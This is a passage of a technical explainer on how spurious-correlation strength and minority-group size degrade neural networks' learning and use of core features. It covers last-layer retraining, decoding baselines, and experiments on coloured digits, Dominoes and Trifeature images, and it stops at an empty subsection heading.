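# How spurious-correlation strength and minority-group size degrade core features

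## What is varied and what is measured

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that helps predict the label but has nothing to do with what makes the label correct. For example, if most of the waterbirds in a set of training photographs stand in front of water, a program trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds can get most of the photographs right from the background alone. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a more worrying case from medical imaging, in which networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to particular hospitals. The property that determines the correct label (the bird, the diseased lung) is called the core feature, and the property that merely agrees with the label in the training data (the water,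 the token) is called the spurious feature.

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and the final layer takes a weighted sum of the last set to produce a prediction. A network can therefore get a duck in a forest wrong either because the earlier layers never computed anything useful about the bird, or because they did and the final layer gives that information too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues found in 2022 that the second failure is common. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all training examples, and it often produces networks that represent the bird well but still base their predictions on the background.

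As photographs of ducks in forests become rarer in the training set, the information about the bird might fade slowly, vanish at some point, or survive even when no such photograph is left. Which of these an experimenter finds depends on what they vary and what they measure.

### Four groups of images

Take 10,000 training images, half of them waterbirds and half landbirds, with 95% of each kind in its usual surroundings.

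| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 4,750 | 250 |
| Landbird | 250 | 4,750 |

Each cell is a group. The correlation strength, λ, is the fraction of images in which background and bird agree. Here that is 9,500 out of 10,000, or 0.95. The other 500 images are minority examples, and their fraction, 1 − λ, is the minority share. With the total held at 10,000, the group sizes change with λ as follows.

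| λ | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 0.95 | 4,750 | 250 | 250 | 4,750 |
| 0.99 | 4,950 | 50 | 50 | 4,950 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

At a correlation strength of 0.5, the background carries no information about the bird. Raising the strength from 0.95 to 0.99 removes four out of every five minority examples, and raising it to 1 removes them all.

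The minority share and the minority count are separate quantities, although they change together in this table. At λ = 0.99, a set of 10,000 images holds 100 minority examples, while a set of a million holds 10,000. The share determines how much the minority examples weigh in the average loss, while the count determines how many different ducks in forests the network trains on, and so whether it could get them right just by memorising them. Deleting minority images lowers both, whereas adding majority images lowers only the share. Some experiments have no fixed count because they draw fresh examples at every training step, so longer training means more minority examples at the same share.

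### Converting between scales

Papers on this subject use different scales, and two of them give λ opposite meanings. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, define λ as above. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, use λ for the minority share, so their 0.1 is 0.9 here and their correlation is strongest near zero. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) uses η for the minority share. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, use a group ratio g, the minority count divided by the majority count, so λ = 1/(1 + g). Their most unequal setting, g = 0.05, corresponds to λ ≈ 0.952.

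For two features with two equally common values each, λ also converts to the ordinary correlation coefficient. If we code each feature as +1 or −1, their product is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, so its average is λ − (1 − λ) = 2λ − 1. This average is the correlation coefficient because both features have mean zero and variance one. Qiu and colleagues prove that data at strength λ are a mixture, with a fraction 2λ − 1 in which the features always agree and a fraction 2(1 − λ) in which they are unrelated. Of our 10,000 images at λ = 0.95, we can think of 9,000 as forced to agree and 1,000 as paired at random. Half of the random pairs disagree, which gives the 500 minority examples.

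The conversion from λ to the correlation coefficient assumes balanced classes. Waterbirds, the standard bird dataset, has groups of 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057 training images, so λ = 0.95. The conversion gives 0.90, but the actual coefficient is 0.87 because about three quarters of the images belong to one class.

Correlation strengths for features with more than two values must be converted before they can be compared with λ. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, built images from ten shapes and ten colours and gave each shape a matching colour. They measure correlation by p, the probability that an image has the matching colour given its shape. At p = 0.5, half of the triangles are red and the rest take one of the other nine colours at random. Chance agreement with ten colours is only 0.1, so p = 0.5 is a correlation here, unlike λ = 0.5 between two-valued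 features. Under the same mixture reading, the fraction of images with a forced match is (Kp − 1)/(K − 1), where K is the number of values. This reduces to 2p − 1 when K is 2. For ten colours and p = 0.5 the fraction is 0.44, about as strong as λ = 0.72 between two-valued features.

| λ (two values) | Minority share | 2λ − 1 | Group ratio | Equally strong p (ten values) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
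| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.053 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 0.982 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

### Measuring what the network uses

A network that follows only the background gets every majority image right and every minority image wrong. On test images with the same mix as the training set, it scores 95% when λ is 0.95 and 99% when λ is 0.99, although the network is no better, so average accuracy is close to useless here. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across the groups, is 0% for this network in both cases. A network that follows only the bird scores about the same in all four groups. Worst-group accuracy therefore measures use, meaning how far the network's own predictions follow the core feature when the spurious feature conflicts with it.

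A low score can mean that a network never learned about birds, or that it learned about them but relied more on the background. Removing the spurious feature from the test images may not distinguish these cases, because the test still measures which features the network uses rather than which it has learned. Kirichenko and colleagues used this test and explain how it can mislead. In their Dominoes images, the top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1 (the spurious feature), and the bottom half shows a harder picture that determines the label. They blacked out the top half, but a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network may treat an empty top half as something like a 1 and continue to predict from it.

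### Last-layer retraining

To measure what is present, researchers freeze the network and try to read the core feature out of its activations. The usual tool is last-layer retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues call their version deep feature reweighting, or DFR, and it goes like this:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the correlated data.
2. Discard the final linear layer and freeze everything before it.
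3. Run held-out images through the frozen part and record, for each image, the numbers that would have entered the final layer. This list of numbers is the image's embedding.
4. Balance the groups by keeping every image in the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others. Rescale each number in the embeddings to mean zero and standard deviation one.
5. Fit a new linear layer to these embeddings by logistic regression.
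6. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times, average the ten sets of weights, and test the result on new images.

Write e(x) for the embedding of image x and y = ±1 for its label. Step 5 then looks for weights w and an offset b that minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−y(w·e(x) + b))) + α‖w‖₁.

The last term, the sum of the absolute weights times a constant α, pushes many weights to exactly zero. Kirichenko and colleagues include it because the held-out set is small relative to the length of the embeddings, so without the penalty the model could fit chance patterns. They choose α by worst-group accuracy on half of the validation data.

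The background no longer predicts the label in the balanced images, so relying on it does not improve the new layer's accuracy. The rest of the network is frozen, so the new layer's output is a weighted sum that could already be computed from the embedding. The new layer's accuracy is the decoded accuracy, and it measures presence. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used it to compare training methods in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. On Waterbirds, two methods differed greatly in use but hardly at all in presence. Worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with a method designed to protect the worst group. After last-layer retraining, the figures were 91.1% and 90%.

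Some papers report correlations instead of accuracies. Qiu and colleagues use a "core correlation" to measure use of the core feature and a "decoded core correlation" to measure its presence, both computed on balanced data. An accuracy of a corresponds to a correlation of 2a − 1, so a core correlation of 0.95 means 97.5% of predictions are correct.

Hill and colleagues varied the group ratio separately in the training set and the held-out set, and found that retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was the better balanced of the two. Until recently it was unclear why retraining helps, because it sometimes seemed to work even when the held-out images had the same imbalance as the training set. Hill and colleagues first hypothesized that the training embeddings collapse onto one point per class, dominated by the majority groups, and that refitting on uncollapsed held-out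 embeddings finds a boundary with wide margins on both sides. But the embeddings had not collapsed after three times the usual training, and the refitted layer was still far from the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps.

That fits what Qiu and colleagues found in their networks, where retraining on balanced data reduced the final-layer weights on the neurons that carried the spurious feature. If the held-out images are imbalanced, the new layer can still gain accuracy by relying on the background, so its accuracy reflects both which features the network represents and which ones the layer uses.

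### A ceiling and a floor for decoded accuracy

Suppose the decoded accuracy is 92%. Is the core feature there? The number alone does not settle it.

Decoded core correlation needs an upper reference, because some core features are hard to learn under any conditions. Kirichenko and colleagues train and test a separate network on images that contain only the core feature; a network trained at λ = 0.5 serves the same purpose. The reference should have the same architecture and training procedure as the network under study. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), two common procedures for adjusting a network's weights, on artificial data at λ = 0.9. The Adam networks had the higher decoded core correlation, so part of the gap between an SGD network at λ = 0.9 and an Adam network at λ = 0.5 would come from the training procedure rather than the spurious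 feature.

The lower baseline should be the accuracy of decoding from an untrained network, because chance, 50% for two classes, is much too low. Hermann and Lampinen decoded features from networks with random weights. In one test, each image showed a large letter drawn in small copies of another letter, with 23 possible answers, so chance was 4.3%. A linear readout of the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, a standard image network, identified both the large and the small letter with more than 60% accuracy. Accuracy was about 25% in ResNet-50, a deeper network, and within AlexNet it fell from layer to layer after the convolutional part. The baseline therefore depends on the architecture and the layer, and it has to be measured in the same architecture and at the same layer as the result it is compared with.

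A network trained on the spurious feature alone gives a stricter baseline for decoded accuracy, because its general-purpose detectors of edges and strokes may also help classify the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on only the 0-or-1 half of the Dominoes images, then refitted the last layer to classify the other half, which these networks had never seen. Accuracy was 92.5% when the other half was a second pair of digits, 92.1% when it was a coat or a dress, and 61.4% when it was a car or a truck. A decoded accuracy of 92% would therefore be very good evidence that a network had learned about cars and trucks, but no evidence of learning about coats and dresses.

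We can use the two references to distinguish three conditions. The core feature is *present but unused* if its decoded accuracy is about as high as in a network trained without the spurious correlation, but the network's own predictions do not follow it. It is *degraded* if decoded accuracy is clearly below that level but above the floor. It is *absent* if decoded accuracy is no better than the floor. Some trace of an absent feature may remain, since even random weights let a good deal through, but training on the correlated data added nothing a linear readout could find. A more complicated decoder might find more, although Hermann and Lampinen recovered little extra with nonlinear decoders in one of their experiments.

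### Three things called a threshold

Researchers often describe the loss of the core feature as sudden. "Sudden" could mean a steep but smooth curve, a cutoff caused by limited training or data, or a break at exactly λ = 1, and each of these needs different evidence.

The curve looks steep partly because of the choice of horizontal axis. In a hypothetical case, decoded accuracy falls by five points every time the minority share shrinks tenfold.

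| λ | Minority share | log₁₀ of the share | Decoded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −1 | 95% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −2 | 90% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | −3 | 85% |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | −4 | 80% |

This decline is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the minority share, with no threshold. On a chart of λ from 0.5 to 1, the fall from 90% to 80% looks abrupt because it occupies only the last 2% of the width. In general, if A is the accuracy and m = 1 − λ is the minority share, then dA/dλ = −(1/m) · dA/d(ln m). The same decline per tenfold reduction in m therefore looks a hundred times steeper at λ = 0.999 than at λ = 0.9. A fall that stays sharp on the logarithmic axis, such as from 95% to 60% when the share halves, is more likely to reflect a real threshold.

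A *budget cutoff* appears when the network would eventually learn the core feature but training stops first. Qiu and colleagues found that the training time needed to learn the core feature barely changed with λ up to a point and then rose abruptly, yet even at λ = 0.99 their networks eventually learned it perfectly. If all the runs stop after the same amount of training, the results will look like a sharp cutoff, with the core feature in use below some λ and not above it. More training raises that λ. For example, if the time needed doubles whenever the minority share halves, then doubling the training halves the minority share at which the cutoff appears.

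In related theoretical work, LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy on minority examples, which measures use of the core feature, tends to zero in their model if the minority share shrinks fast enough as the inputs grow longer. This happens even with an amount of training data that would be enough to learn the core feature by itself. When the minority share is constant, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature.

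Limited data can produce a cutoff too. The chance that a random sample of n images contains no minority examples is λⁿ. At λ = 0.9999, 37% of training sets with 10,000 images would contain none, which in effect puts them at λ = 1. With 100,000 images, the chance is below 0.01%.

That leaves the *identification break* at λ = 1, which no amount of data or training can move. On the 10,000 images from the start of this section, a rule that labels by the background makes 500 errors at λ = 0.95 and 100 at λ = 0.99, while a rule that labels by the bird makes none. The gap closes smoothly, but as long as it is above zero the bird rule is better, and a learner with enough data could in principle find that out. At λ = 1 the two rules give the same answer on every training image, so nothing in the images or labels marks the bird as the core feature. Qiu and colleagues note that researchers call such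 tasks underspecified. Kirichenko and colleagues tested both tasks, naming the bird and naming the background, and their networks trained without minority examples scored below 40% on the worst group in each.

At λ = 1, the training data no longer determine the intended answer, but the network's representation of the core feature is not necessarily degraded. The network may have learned about birds from other data beforehand. It may also learn both features, since the loss does not prevent this. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on pairs of features that predicted the label equally well and found one feature much easier to decode than the other. Whether the weaker feature is degraded or absent has to be measured in each case.

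The logarithmic axis cannot show this last kind of threshold, because zero has no logarithm. An experiment has to compare λ = 1 with the smallest nonzero minority shares it can manage. The Dominoes experiments tested λ = 0.95, 0.99 and 1. If decoded accuracy drops between 0.99 and 1, the drop could reflect a steep curve, a budget cutoff or a break at 1. Runs at λ = 0.999 and 0.9999, repeated with more training and more data, would help distinguish these possibilities.

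## Small image networks trained from scratch

A network that starts from random weights learns only from its training set. If its activations reveal more about the core feature than those of an untrained network, it must have learned that extra information from the correlated data. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues ran two experiments on such networks, one with coloured digits and one with images that place an easy picture above a harder one. In both, they raised the correlation strength to 1 and measured how much the same networks used the core feature and how much of it was present in their activations.

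### Coloured digits

Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into five classes (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on to 8 or 9) and assigned each class a colour. They gave a fraction λ of the images their own class's colour and the rest one of the other four colours at random. The shape of the digit is the core feature and the colour is the spurious feature. Five classes and five colours make 25 groups, of which 20 are minority groups.

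The network had three convolutional layers of 6, 16 and 32 filters and trained for five passes over the data. A tenth of the training images were held out for retraining the last layer. Those images and the test images had random colours, so a network that used only colour would score 20% on average and 0% on the worst group.

Holding out a tenth of MNIST's 60,000 training images leaves 54,000, or about 10,800 per class. The minority images of each class are split among four colours, so each minority group has about 10,800 × (1 − λ)/4 images, which is 135 at λ = 0.95 and 13 or 14 at λ = 0.995.

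| λ | Minority images in total | Images per minority group | Worst-group accuracy (use) | Same, after last-layer retraining (presence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (no correlation) | 43,200 | 2,160 | 94.5% | not reported |
| 0.8 | 10,800 | 540 | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 0.9 | 5,400 | 270 | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 0.95 | 2,700 | 135 | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 0.995 | 270 | 13 or 14 | 0% | 80.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 77.3% |

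The accuracies are averages over three runs. Chance agreement is 0.5 for two-valued features but 0.2 for five colours, so λ = 0.8 here is about as strong as 0.875 between two-valued features, and 0.95 is about as strong as 0.969.

As the spurious correlation strengthened, the network's use of the core feature collapsed long before the feature's presence in its activations did. At λ = 0.95, the network's worst-group accuracy was 54 points below its level without a correlation, while the decoded accuracy was only 2.9 points below. That 2.9-point gap is about four times its standard error, so it is probably real, but the 0.7-point gap at λ = 0.8 is within the noise. At λ = 0.995, the network misclassified every image in its worst group, yet a new final layer on the same activations got at least 80% right in every group.

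Decoded accuracy fell by 1.2 points when the minority share was halved from 0.2 to 0.1, and by another 1.0 when it was halved again to 0.05. At that rate per halving, the tenfold cut from 0.05 to 0.005 would have lowered accuracy by about 4 points, to near 88%, but it fell by 11. The decline therefore steepens somewhere between 135 and 14 images per minority group. The experiment has no measurements in that range, so the decline may steepen smoothly, or accuracy may drop abruptly at, say, 50 images per group. Runs at λ = 0.98 and 0.99, with 54 and 27 images per group, would narrow this down.

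Plotted against the logarithm of the minority share, decoded accuracy is nearly flat, then falls, and must nearly flatten again near the end. Removing the last 270 minority images lowered it by only another 3 points, about the average drop for each halving of the minority share between λ = 0.95 and 0.995. There is little sign of a special break at λ = 1. By λ = 0.995, most of the information the new final layer could decode from the network did not depend on minority examples.

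We can't tell how much of that final 77.3% comes from what the network learned in training, because Kirichenko and colleagues reported no floor for this task. If a network trained on colours alone scored 77% after last-layer retraining, the core feature would be absent at λ = 1 and nearly absent at 0.995. If it scored 50%, the core feature would only be degraded.

Five passes is also very little training. The network processed minority images only 1,350 times at λ = 0.995, compared with 13,500 at λ = 0.95. With more training, the fall might have come at a smaller minority share, or the network might have memorised the 270 minority images. Because the experiment used only one training length, it cannot separate the effect of too little training from that of too few minority examples.

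*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) also varied λ on coloured digits, but reported only how much models used the core feature. Ordinary training reached 30.9% accuracy on the worst group at λ = 0.8, and between 7.8% and 10.1% at 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. The best methods in the comparison reached only about 73% at λ = 0.8, so this version of the task is probably harder or noisier than the 2022 version, and accuracies from the two are not comparable.

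Methods that protect small groups give more informative results. Group DRO, which gives extra weight to whichever group has the highest loss, scored 73.1%, 72.7% and 70.7% at λ = 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, but only 38.7% at 0.99. Resampling the training data produced a similar drop, from 70.7% at 0.95 to 45.4% at 0.99. Such methods remove much of the advantage of following colour, so when they fail, it is probably because too few minority images remained for the networks to learn the shapes. The bend for these images would then lie between 0.95 and 0.99, which fits the gap in the 2022 measurements. This evidence is indirect, because nobody retrained the last layer of these networks to check what they represented.

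### Digits above vehicles

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) reported a much bleaker result two years before Kirichenko and colleagues. Each image had an MNIST digit above a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class showed a 0 above a car, and every image in the other showed a 1 above a truck, so the digit and the vehicle always agreed and λ was 1.

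Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on 50,000 images that each combined a digit and a vehicle, either of which predicted the label. To find out which half a network relied on, they replaced one half with the same half of another, randomly chosen image, so that it no longer predicted the label. Randomizing the digits reduced the networks to guessing, while randomizing the vehicles left their accuracy unchanged and the numerical scores behind their predictions essentially the same. Yet the vehicles could be learned, since GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% accuracy when it trained on vehicles alone. Shah and colleagues called this extreme simplicity bias, meaning that a network relies completely on the simplest feature and ignores harder ones that predict the label equally well.

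One study defined a feature as simpler if a boundary with fewer straight pieces could separate the classes using it. In artificial data with one feature that needed a single straight cut and 249 that needed several, networks relied on the simple feature. Scrambling the other 249 had no effect on how well the networks ranked the examples.

One of their artificial datasets comes close to testing a weaker correlation. The simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each of the complex features predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. They scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training data, so they had fitted most of the exceptions without learning the complex features. The image experiments did not include a version with a weaker correlation.

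All of these tests measure the network's output, so Shah and colleagues showed that their networks did not use the vehicles, but did not test whether the networks represented them.

### The same images at 95%, 99% and 100%

Kirichenko and colleagues studied that question using three versions of these stacked images, known as Dominoes. The top half was always a 0 or a 1. The bottom half was a 7 or a 9 in the first version, a coat or a dress in the second, and a car or a truck in the third. The team trained ResNet-20, a small image network, from random weights for 500 passes over the training data at λ = 0.95, 0.99 and 1, then retrained the last layer on balanced images.

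At λ = 1, their networks relied on the top digit alone and scored 0% on the worst group, as Shah and colleagues would have predicted. At λ = 0.95 and 0.99, decoded accuracy in all three versions nearly matched the accuracy of a network trained and tested on the bottom half alone. The versions differ at λ = 1, where each must be compared with its floor, the decoded accuracy of a network trained only on the top digits.

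| Core feature | Floor | Decoded accuracy at λ = 0.95 and 0.99 | Decoded accuracy at λ = 1 | Condition at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | near the ceiling | about 99% | present but unused |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | near the ceiling | about the same as the floor | absent, as far as this test can tell |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | near the ceiling | about the same as the floor | absent |

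The digit version shows that a network can learn a core feature even when it doesn't need that feature to fit the training data. With no minority images, the 0 or 1 on top was enough to classify every training image correctly, and the network's predictions ignored the harder digit below, a 7 or 9. Training on the stacked images still cut the decoding error for that digit from 7.5% to about 1%.

At λ = 1, the network clearly failed to learn about vehicles. Training with a vehicle in every image left it no better at telling cars from trucks than training on digits alone. A network can reach about 95% on this task, while one that has never seen a vehicle gets 61.4%, so there was plenty of room to detect learning, and at λ = 0.99 the network did improve. Shah and colleagues had tested the same pairing of digits and vehicles. Their networks' outputs did not depend on the vehicles, probably because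 the networks had no representation of them. It would have been wrong to draw the same conclusion about a 7 or a 9 from the same kind of output test.

Decoded accuracy for the garments was high at λ = 1, but this does not establish that the network learned a garment feature and left it unused, because a network never trained on coats scored just as well. Coats and dresses differ in outline, and edge detectors learned from a 0 and a 1 are presumably enough to pick up most of that difference. The network may have learned something about garments that duplicated what it had already learned from the digits, or it may have learned nothing about them. The test's floor of 92.1% leaves too little room to distinguish these two possibilities.

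The vehicle feature therefore goes from present to absent somewhere between λ = 0.99 and λ = 1. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of each vehicle, and Kirichenko and colleagues held out a fifth of their data. If each picture appears once, λ = 0.99 leaves about 80 minority images, or 40 per group. Those 80 were apparently enough for the network to learn about trucks, although 270 were not enough to keep decoded accuracy near its ceiling in the coloured-digit networks. Longer training may explain part of this difference, since showing the network 80 images in each of 500 passes gives 40,000 minority presentations, about thirty times as many as in the coloured-digit run at λ = 0.995.

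### A less favourable repeat

*The Rich and the Simple* repeated the vehicle experiment in 2025 at λ = 0.95 and 0.99 and found far less of the core feature. It trained two larger networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, from random weights, each with both SGD and Adam. The figures below are worst-group accuracies averaged over five runs.

| Network and procedure | Use, λ = 0.95 | Use, λ = 0.99 | Presence, λ = 0.95 | Presence, λ = 0.99 |
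|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 0.8% | 0% | 71.0% | 60.4% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 14.2% | 0.2% | 84.7% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-34, SGD | 0.2% | 0.2% | 59.3% | 47.6% |
| ResNet-34, Adam | 9.6% | 0.1% | 82.7% | 69.1% |

Raising λ from 0.95 to 0.99 removes four fifths of the minority images, and it lowered decoded accuracy by 11 to 14 points in every row. Switching from SGD to Adam changed accuracy by at least as much. ResNet-18 trained with Adam at λ = 0.99 represented the vehicles about as well as ResNet-18 trained with SGD at λ = 0.95.

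In these networks the core feature was already degraded at λ = 0.95. It may have been absent in ResNet-18 trained with SGD at λ = 0.99, because the result of 60.4% is close to the 61.4% that Kirichenko and colleagues measured for a network that had not been trained on vehicle images. This comparison is rough because they used a different architecture. The SGD results at λ = 0.99 also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 7 points for ResNet-18 and 9 for ResNet-34.

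Removing the spurious feature from the test images can understate what a network has learned about the core feature. In an extreme example from the same runs, the SGD-trained ResNet-18 at λ = 0.95 scored 1.7% on the worst group with the digit blacked out, as if it had learned nothing about vehicles. Retraining its last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.0%.

Kirichenko and colleagues got nearly perfect decoding at both strengths, which may be explained by at least three differences in their SGD runs. They used ResNet-20, a narrow network with far fewer weights than ResNet-18 despite its higher number. Their weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was a hundred times stronger. Their starting learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was 0.01 instead of 0.001.

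Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence that the learning rate matters. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, they trained networks on pairs of digits in which a dim digit determined the label and a brighter one agreed with the label in all but 2.5% of images. Networks trained with higher learning rates scored better on test images without the correlation, which meas how much they used the dim digit. Their neurons also responded more selectively to the dim digit's class, which is evidence about how the networks represented it. Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to minority examples that networks misclassify with high confidence, which happens more often at high learning rates.

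They saw similar gains in use on coloured digits and on a ten-class version of Dominoes, but they fixed the minority share at 2.5% or 10% in each dataset. Their results therefore do not show how the learning rate affects the fall in decoded accuracy. Showing this would require runs at several learning rates for each λ. Without those runs, the learning rate and the other two differences are all plausible explanations for the disagreement about vehicles.

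Networks sometimes still use the core feature when the spurious correlation is perfect and there are no minority examples in training, either. *The Rich and the Simple* added a coloured patch, two pixels by two, to the corner of MNIST images. The patch was red on every 0 and green on every 1 and 2. The colours were reversed at test time, so a network that relied only on the patch would get everything wrong. A two-layer network trained with SGD still got 66.6% right, and one trained with Adam got 86%. Evidently, networks can use a core feature that is almost as easy to learn as the spurious one, as the digit was here and the truck beneath a 1 was not.

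### Core and spurious signals in the same channels

Decoded accuracy can also fall because of how a network summarises an image. A convolutional layer produces a stack of grids, called channels, and each channel records how strongly some pattern appears at each position in the image. Many image networks then average each channel over all positions, a step called global average pooling, and pass one number per channel to the final layer. Last-layer retraining can use only these averages, which make up the embedding.

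Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, found that this averaging mixes core and spurious information. They trained ResNet-18 from random weights on a ten-class version of Dominoes, in which ten kinds of object sat below ten digits and λ was 0.95. To measure how much each half mattered, they did the following:

1. Replace the object in an image with the object from another image, and add up the absolute changes in the network's output. Call the total E_core.
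2. Restore the object, replace the digit instead, and call the total change E_spurious.
3. Compute E_core / (E_core + E_spurious) and average it over many images.

A score of 100% means that only the object affects the output, and 0% means that only the digit does. The score measures how much the network uses the object relative to the digit when it is computed on the network's predictions. It was 95.6% for a network trained without the correlation and 69.9% for one trained with it. Retraining the last layer of the second network raised its score only to 81.6%, so it still responded to the digit.

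By the same calculation, many whole channels scored around 50%, meaning that objects and digits affected them about equally. Single positions within a channel, however, mostly scored near 0% or 100%. A typical channel thus responded to the digit in its upper part and to the object in its lower part, and averaging over positions combined the two responses. The final layer can change the weight of this combined response, but it cannot remove the digit's contribution.

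Chew and Wang replaced the averaging with an attention module, which weights each position separately for each image. They trained the module and a new final layer on 1,000 balanced images and left the rest of the network frozen. The score for the object's influence rose to 95.2%, almost the same as without the correlation. When they trained the module to predict the digit instead, the score was 6.1%. So the frozen channels already contained both signals in a form that a suitable readout could separate.

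Accuracy on minority images also improved, but by less, from 67.5% with ordinary training to 75.6% after last-layer retraining and 79.0% with the attention module. These figures are averages over all minority images, so they can't be compared with the worst-group figures above. The ordinary network also had an advantage, because Chew and Wang added the 1,000 balanced images to its training set. If the ten digits are equally common in those images, about 900 of them break the usual pairing, which would raise the training set's minority share from 4.9% to 6.8%.

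So the usual decoded accuracy can understate how much of the core feature a network represents, here by about 3 points. But a more powerful readout may learn the feature itself instead of finding it in the network. To test this, Chew and Wang retrained the last convolutional layer together with the final layer on a different dataset of animals against various backgrounds. This involved many more adjustable weights than the attention module but helped less, so the readout's size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

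It is unclear whether stronger correlations cause more mixing. Chew and Wang ran one comparison at λ = 0.90, where the three minority accuracies were 75.5%, 81.7% and 82.6%. The attention module's advantage over last-layer retraining was 0.9 points there, compared with 3.4 points at λ = 0.95. However, the results at 0.90 varied by nearly 2 points between runs, and there are no measurements above 0.95. Mixing may not be inevitable. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theoretical model, which has no averaging over positions, provides preliminary evidence that the core and spurious features settle in separate groups of neurons when λ is constant.

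The ten-class images also show why group size can be a poor guide to how much data a network has to learn from. Each class had 4,180 images with its usual digit and 24 with each of the other nine. A network learning what a truck looks like can draw on all 216 trucks with an unusual digit across those nine groups. The coloured digits of 2022 had 540 minority images per class at λ = 0.95 and 54 at λ = 0.995.

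Chew and Wang also tested coloured digits, where shape and colour occupy the same pixels. The attention module did about as well as last-layer retraining there, so choosing better positions would probably not recover what Kirichenko and colleagues' coloured-digit networks lost between λ = 0.95 and 0.995.

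## Experiments on which of two correlated features is represented

In the Dominoes images, a perfect correlation left one kind of core feature decodable but not another, so the outcome depends on the difficulty of the core feature as well as on λ. Hermann and Lampinen studied this in 2020 by pairing easy and hard features in images and in binary strings. In the images, training improved the representation of the core feature at every imperfect correlation they tested. In the strings, networks failed to learn the core feature even though many training examples contradicted the spurious one.

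### Shapes, textures and colours

Hermann and Lampinen built the Trifeature dataset, in which each image shows one object at a random position and angle, with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They drew training sets of 4,900 images and labelled them by one feature, such as shape. A second feature, such as colour, matched the label feature with a probability that ranged from 0.1, where the two are unrelated, to 1, where they always match. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on these images for 90 epochs and then froze the networks. To decode each feature from the frozen networks, they fitted a linear readout on images in which the features were uncorrelated.

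They compared the results with the same readout from an untrained network.

| p | Core feature | Core feature, compared with an untrained network | Other feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.8 | The label feature | Easier to decode | About as decodable as in an untrained network, or less so by a roughly constant amount |
| 0.9 | The label feature | Easier to decode | Slightly easier to decode than in an untrained network |
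| 1 | The harder of the two | Harder to decode in some layers | Much easier to decode than the core feature |

Up to p = 0.9, the label feature always matches the label, so it is the core feature, and the curve that stays flat from 0.1 to 0.8 describes the spurious one. The flat curve means that a network keeps about as much of a spurious feature when it matches the label 80% of the time as when it matches by chance. It is not evidence that an unused core feature survives a stronger correlation. The core feature did stay above its level in an untrained network, so it was not absent, but it may still have been degraded.

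*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) later found a similar result with coloured pictures of clothing. A linear readout could recover the colour from a convolutional network's activations even when the colours were random and so irrelevant to the task.

At p = 1 the two features always match, so the training data doesn't show which one is core. Training on such data can still make the harder feature less decodable than in an untrained network. When shape always matched colour, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet, but shape fell below its untrained level at two of the three layers tested. When shape always matched texture, texture fell below its untrained level at one layer. ResNet-50 showed the same ranking of features, and shape again fell below its untrained level when it always matched colour.

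These features were therefore absent at those layers, and training had made them harder to decode than they were from a network with random weights. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to name one feature while the others varied at random, with no relation to the label, decoding accuracy for the others also fell below its untrained level, though it stayed above chance. A hard feature that predicts the label perfectly can thus be represented no better than an irrelevant one if an easier feature predicts the label equally well.

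Hermann and Lampinen measured nothing between p = 0.9, where the harder feature is above its untrained level, and p = 1, where it is below. For features with ten values, p = 0.9 is only about as strong a correlation as λ = 0.94 between two-valued features. It leaves 490 minority images out of 4,900, whereas p = 0.99 would leave 49 and p = 0.999 about five. The fall could happen gradually over this range, abruptly at some small number of minority images, or only when the last one is removed.

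### A reliable but difficult feature

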